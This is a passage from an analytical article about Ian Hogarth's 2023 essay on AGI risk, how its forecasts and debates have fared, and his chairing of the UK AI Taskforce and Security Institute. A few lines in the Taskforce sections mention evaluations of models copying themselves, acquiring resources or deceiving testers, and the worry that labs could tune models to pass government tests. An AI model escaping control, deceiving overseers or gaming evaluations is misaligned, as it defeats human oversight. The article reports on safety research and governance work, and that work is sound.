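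Evidence since then has given Hogarth's view more support. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. AI systems now meet one of the two parts of Hogarth's definition of AGI, producing new scientific knowledge, but they cannot yet do every task a person can. Even so, an estimate of half a century looks much harder to defend than it did in 2023.

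A short timeline does not by itself make AGI dangerous. LeCun accepts that human-level AI will come, but he said that people will not build it if it is dangerous, according to an article on Marxistarkiv. He was speaking in a public debate with Yoshua Bengio, a fellow Turing Award winner who had signed the pause letter. But in Hogarth's account of the race, people who see the danger may build the system anyway if they expect a rival to build it first. Amodei (2026) has since conceded much of this point, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute.

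### Extinction and present harms

The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, rejected the pause letter's priorities. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* argued that the harms of AI are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it, so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. The statement also dismissed talk of an all-powerful AI as hype that attracts attention and capital. Mitchell, one of its signatories, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

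Hogarth reported the statement in his essay and replied that present and future harms overlap and that an industry spending billions could afford to address both. His examples of present harm included deepfakes and the distress of people who had grown attached to a chatbot. He also noted a point of agreement with Gebru, who had said in a talk that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe and that engineers should build well-defined systems for limited purposes. His own two regimes are similar to what she advised.

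His reply is more convincing about money than about political attention, because a legislature has limited time and a law against God-like AI would do little for someone refused a loan by a faulty algorithm. Gebru's side also had a point about who benefits from dramatic warnings. Six weeks after the essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. Neither company stopped training larger models. But Geoffrey Hinton also signed the statement, weeks after leaving Google, so commercial interest cannot explain the fear in general.

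### Whether anyone could coordinate a slowdown

Critics doubted both the pause letter and the essay on this point. Fortune (2023) quoted the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng as saying that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that it would be terrible policy for them to halt a technology they did not understand. It also reported that BCS, the British professional body for computing, called the pause unrealistic and a gift to bad actors. Thornhill praised the essay but found it hard to imagine how anyone could quickly create the international agency Hogarth wanted.

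So far the sceptics have been right about institutions, since no government has created The Island and the leading labs have not merged. The phrase "Cern for AI" caught on, partly because others, including the scientist Gary Marcus, were promoting it at the same time. Hogarth wanted a Cern to end the AI race, but in Brussels the phrase came to mean one that would help Europe compete in it. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, proposing to pool research as Cern does so that Europe can become "a global leader in AI innovation".

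The labs have moved closer to Hogarth than his critics expected. He had written that a lab leader who acted as a statesman and guided the world to a safer path would win more respect than one who took it to the brink. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to go public and should not be trusted to set the pace. Hogarth would probably agree in part, since he wanted governments in charge.

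A workable method for slowing the race is also emerging. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own loss figures, but warned that loss doesn't capture what a model learns in later training. These proposals are voluntary and come from American companies, while Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that global guardrails need the support of both Washington and Beijing.

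### Whether China would race ahead

In May 2023, without mentioning Hogarth, John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI warned that a state that slows its AI for ethical reasons risks giving less scrupulous rivals a devastating advantage. They still wanted a global agreement, and suggested that democracies first agree on guidelines among themselves, then dilute them as far as necessary to bring China in.

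Hogarth had given two reasons to worry less. He thought the Chinese Communist Party would not let a company build an AGI that could become more powerful than Xi Jinping, and that American chip sanctions would keep China from overtaking DeepMind or OpenAI. The investor kai1527427 called the argument about Xi the essay's "sad anticlimax". That argument remains untested, because no Chinese company has come close to building such an AGI with a system the party wanted to stop.

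The argument about chips has held up in the literal sense that Chinese labs have not taken the lead, but they are close behind. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A six-month pause by American labs alone could therefore use up most or all of their lead, at least in hacking. On these figures, a pause would have to include all key actors at the same time, as the pause letter proposed.

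### The forecasts

Hogarth predicted that models trained in 2024 would use "as much as 100 times the compute of today's largest models". The largest in April 2023 was GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of the main models that followed:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
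| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 |

Several of these estimates are inferred from test scores and could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the forecast would still be wrong. Even Grok-3, from Musk's company xAI, falls well short of a hundredfold rise. Hogarth's wording, "as much as", and OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's compute partly excuse the error. The 2024 models used up to 38 times the 10^24 listed in his own table. He was also extending a real pattern, since each earlier GPT model had been about a hundred times larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke this pattern by using less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

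Training compute has stayed well below Hogarth's forecast. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, less than five times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would have improved roughly twentyfold from April 2023 to the end of 2024. Combined with the near-doubling of compute, that gives something like a 35-fold increase in effective compute. Hogarth was therefore much closer on how capable the models would become than on how much computing they would need.

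The error matters for his policy because regulating access to chips works best if dangerous models need enormous numbers of them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) concluded from Anthropic's figures that computers too small to monitor may soon be enough for such models. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the most powerful may still have used more.

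Governments missed the deadline Hogarth had given them. The US government tightened its controls on chip exports to China in October 2023 but did not limit what American labs could buy. An executive order that month required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI believes exceeded the threshold, came out the following month.

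Hogarth was right that the race would continue. He closed by warning that someone would eventually cut humans out of the process of improving AI, and that prospect has begun to look less remote. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly used to build their successors, though people still oversee the work.

Hogarth was too pessimistic about what it would take to get the attention of the public and governments. He expected that only "a major misuse event — a catastrophe" would do it. Within a month the White House had summoned the heads of the leading AI companies, and in May Altman and Marcus testified before the US Senate, much as Hogarth had recommended. In June the British government gave Hogarth a job. Amodei's 2026 call to slow down did not follow a catastrophe either, and in November he published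 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation. But no government has yet required a leading lab to slow down, and if Hogarth meant that only a catastrophe would bring about that kind of action, he may still be right.

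## Chairing the UK Taskforce and Institute, and the question of his investments

The British government announced Hogarth's appointment as chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce on 18 June 2023, nine weeks after the *Financial Times* published his essay. The new unit was named after the general-purpose AI systems behind services such as ChatGPT and had an initial budget of £100 million. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. He took no pay because he considered the work a "critical public service", according to TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023).

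In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised him the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* points out that the Vaccine Taskforce had measurable targets, a ring-fenced budget and powers across several departments. Hogarth's unit, by contrast, sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) under ordinary Treasury controls, and had no obvious measure of success comparable to doses delivered. He measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI, the most capable models of the day.

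### From taskforce to institute

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience. Hogarth's unit, which renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, reported in its first progress report that its researchers' combined experience had reached 50 years within 11 weeks (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The total was 150 years by the end of October and 168 by January 2024. These figures show how fast he hired, but they don't measure what the Taskforce produced.

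The early recruits included Yarin Gal, a machine-learning professor at Oxford, as research director, and David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on AGI governance. Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, became the Taskforce's director. Hogarth praised Ilott's "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

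Three of the seven initial members of the advisory board were national security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The other four were Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team; Matt Clifford, the vice-chair; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

By 30 October the Taskforce also had 11 outside partners, according to its second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). They included ARC Evals, which tests whether models can copy themselves and acquire resources, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour. The Taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. Because Isambard-AI was not yet built, the first researchers used computing arranged through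 the prime minister's data science team.

Sunak hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Hogarth's researchers opened it with ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI poses significant risks, and nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* records that on the second day Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI), with Hogarth continuing as chair.

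In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that the institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, and that month it made Leung its chief technology officer (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

### What the institute could and could not do

Hogarth's essay had proposed laws and prohibitions. His new job gave him researchers and access to ministers, but no legal power over any company. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, states that the institute "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. The institute could inform policy, but others would decide what to regulate.

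| Proposal in the 2023 essay | What the Taskforce and AISI could do |
|---|---|
| Confine work on God-like AI to one secure site and outlaw it elsewhere | Study the danger of losing control of AI and advise ministers |
| Make narrowly useful AI pass trials and win a regulator's approval, like a new drug | Test frontier models when developers gave access, without power to delay or block a release |
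| Regulate access to the most advanced chips during 2023 | Advise ministers and help to build public computing for research |
| Question AI leaders under oath, with independent experts cross-examining them | Ask companies for information, which they could refuse |
| Have the leading labs coordinate closely or merge | Encourage them to accept common testing at a summit |

Another complaint in the essay, not listed in the table, was that too few people worked on making AI safe. The institute did more about this than about any of the essay's other complaints. Hogarth hired safety researchers for the state and gave them access to models that academics could not get. TIME reported that he wanted to put them "on a similar footing" to safety researchers in technology companies.

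His published reasons for this approach were practical. He told TIME that Britain could not compete in training leading models, because companies were spending $100 million on a single training run. Safety research, he said, cost much less. In the first progress report he argued that a neutral third party had to test the models, or the companies would be "marking their own homework". In the second report he called a government testing team a crucial step towards holding the companies to account. He still wanted "coordinated action" before developers built more capable systems, but he did not say what that action should be.

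Although his essay had warned mainly about superintelligence, Hogarth told TIME that the Taskforce would put near-term risks first. He gave the example of coding tools, which would also help people carry out cyberattacks, and named the design of dangerous pathogens as another priority. In the second report he quoted the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "the only safety possible is relative" and depends on day-to-day judgement. This was a much more modest aim than that of The Island, where nobody could sell a system until it was provably safe. AISI's founding paper likewise says that the institute's tests will not certify any system as safe.

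Access to the models depended on the companies' goodwill. Sunak had secured a promise of "early or priority access" from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody had settled what the phrase meant. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that British negotiators asked for the models' weights and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. Some researchers also feared that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them, so the labs agreed not to keep logs of AISI's work or require individual testers to identify themselves.

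By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their public launch. One was Google's Gemini Ultra, in which the testers found no significant new risks, according to two of TIME's sources. But citing security and intellectual property, AISI often withheld its results and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell how much the testing had improved safety.

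Some of this weakness came from Britain's position rather than from Hogarth's choices. Most of the leading companies are American, and a British law could not have created The Island. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, but that officials in Washington and Brussels respect it. Parliament could still have given AISI a right to test any model sold in Britain, but the government chose a voluntary system, and Hogarth built the institute within it.

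### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Labour had replaced Sunak's Conservatives in government the previous July. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle also announced a team to study criminal misuse of AI, including to make images of child sexual abuse, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Hogarth endorsed the change, saying "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security".

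Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, disputed this. He pointed out that Sunak had also asked the institute to study bias and the manipulation of public opinion, and that the institute had invited grant applications on those subjects. He saw the new name as part of an effort to align with Donald Trump's administration. That week Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where the American vice president JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

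Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the narrower remit could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed, and that he wasn't sure whether anyone else in government would address them. AI Now objected more to the defence partnership than to the narrower remit. It argued that the partnership turned the institute towards military and security uses of frontier AI, and that the cyber vulnerabilities of frontier AI could themselves threaten national security.

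Hogarth's statement is about half right. Cyberattacks and biological weapons were the first risks he named in September 2023, and he had filled his advisory board with security officials. But the founding paper put both safety and security within the institute's scope, and made societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, one of four priorities for testing. In February 2024 Hogarth himself announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts. Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change" is also hard to reconcile with dropping part of that work.

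Meyer, however, concluded too quickly that AISI had stopped worrying about AI escaping human control. Ten days later a minister told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). The AI Security Institute still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, along with AI's influence on people's views, but it doesn't list bias. It dropped much of its work on discrimination when it changed its name, but still studies the risk that Hogarth's essay was about.

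### The shares he sold and the firm he kept

When Hogarth took the job, he held stakes in companies that the Taskforce would have to test or might hire. The government disclosed at the time that he would sell personal holdings in companies building foundation models or tools to make them safe. DSIT first published the details 16 months after his appointment, in its register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024).

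The February 2025 version of DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* identifies four holdings directly within the Taskforce's scope. He sold his shares in Anthropic, the London alignment start-up Conjecture, and Lakera, which protects language models from attack. He kept a shareholding in Stability AI, which makes image generators, but arranged to receive no personal gain from it. DSIT does not explain why he kept it or who would receive any profit. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that DSIT considered out of scope.

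He sold the shares at their June 2023 value, set when he became chair, regardless of what they were worth when he sold them. This meant he could not profit from anything he did or learned in office. If he had owned £1,000 of Anthropic shares that June and sold them when they were worth £4,000, he would have received £1,000 and forgone the other £3,000.

Investors reportedly valued Anthropic at a little over $4 billion in spring 2023 and at $380 billion in February 2026, about 90 times as much. Each old share gained less than that because the company also issued many new shares. Even if the new shares halved the gain, every £1 of stock Hogarth gave up would have grown to about £45. He missed most of that growth because he sold at all. The price rule cost him only the rise between June 2023 and the sale. Neither the date of the sale nor the size of his stake, which he had called small, is public.

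Hogarth also promised to take no part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information from the job with outside interests. The procurement promise mattered for Faculty. DSIT had judged the company to be outside the Taskforce's scope, yet by October 2023 it was one of the Taskforce's partners. Without a date for the sale of his Faculty shares, nobody outside government can tell whether he still owned them when the partnership began.

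He also remained a general partner at Plural, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within AISI's scope, and to give up any direct economic interest in those companies. The agreement makes an exception where he is only a passive minority investor in a fund, so he could still benefit indirectly if such a fund did well.

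The register gives no values and does not name the holdings that DSIT considered irrelevant to the institute's work. Helsing, a European defence company that Hogarth named in his 2023 essay, does not appear. If he has an interest in it, DSIT may have judged it irrelevant too, a judgement that was easier to defend before AISI began working with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. The listed directorships include Unitary, which uses AI to moderate online content, and Oriole Networks, which develops optical links for AI data centres. Neither builds foundation models, but both could gain or lose from government policy on AI.

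### Criticism of the appointment

The Citizens, a British campaign group of journalists, made the charge of cronyism most directly. In a briefing before the Bletchley summit, *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), the group asked how officials would deal with the present harms of AI, such as biased algorithms and disinformation, when they were "so cosy with Big Tech". Its article for the news site Byline Times, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), focused on Hogarth's colleagues. The group noted, for example, that DeepMind's co-founders had invested in Clifford's company, and that DSIT would not say whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

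The sales answer the narrow charge that Hogarth would profit from his decisions on frontier AI better than the broader charge, because selling shares does not change a person's friends or outlook. Hogarth wrote of people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had been "rooting for the Taskforce" and using their goodwill with company leaders to promote it. In his defence, those contacts helped him hire people a department with one AI researcher would have struggled to attract. Few people in 2023 understood frontier models without having worked for or invested in the companies that made them.

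The government's conflict of interest is probably larger than Hogarth's was, and registering his shareholdings cannot address it. Ministers announced AISI's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its model Claude in public services. The government was seeking help and investment from a company whose models its institute was testing. TIME reported that British officials thought it far more important to keep the labs cooperative than to antagonise them.

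Other critics thought Hogarth and his circle were too frightened of AI. In September 2023 Politico's Laurie Clarke published an article headlined "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". Byline Times made a similar criticism, pointing to Krueger's and Christiano's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has funded much of the research on extinction risk. Like Gebru's institute, it argued that warnings about future AI benefit large companies, and added that such warnings could justify rules that keep out smaller rivals.

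Hogarth did hold such fears, but the evidence that they distorted the Taskforce's work is weak. Its first priorities were cyberattacks and pathogens, and one of its four summit demonstrations dealt with societal harm. Yann LeCun, who had mocked the pause letter, welcomed the institute because he hoped it would bring hard data to a field full of "wild speculations". The critics had a stronger case about priorities. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had recruited in October 2023 to work on social harms, had left the role by February, though Hogarth said they would find other ways to collaborate.

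Plural's move of its headquarters to Estonia is awkward for a different reason, because Hogarth urged Britain in 2018 to keep its own technology companies. But two of the firm's four founders are Estonian, and the move has no obvious connection to his work at AISI.

### Whether he is still chair

Hogarth still appears to be chair. The last term listed in the register ended on 9 December 2025, and the government does not seem to have announced a renewal. But AISI's website named him as chair in late November 2026, on a page that also lists colleagues who started that August and September. The register was last updated in February 2025, so the public account of his interests predates his current term.

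Others now run the institute from day to day. Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who helped set up AISI, became its director in August 2026, replacing Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) also reported that Nate Burnikell had become chief strategy officer. The following month the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would step back from her full-time posts for personal reasons. De Zoete and Burnikell, rather than Hogarth, signed the letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that the institute published at the end of November.

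AISI has outlasted two prime ministers and the department that created it, and now belongs to the Cabinet Office. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion, but still has no power to stop the release of a model. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful systems, but asks whether it is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.
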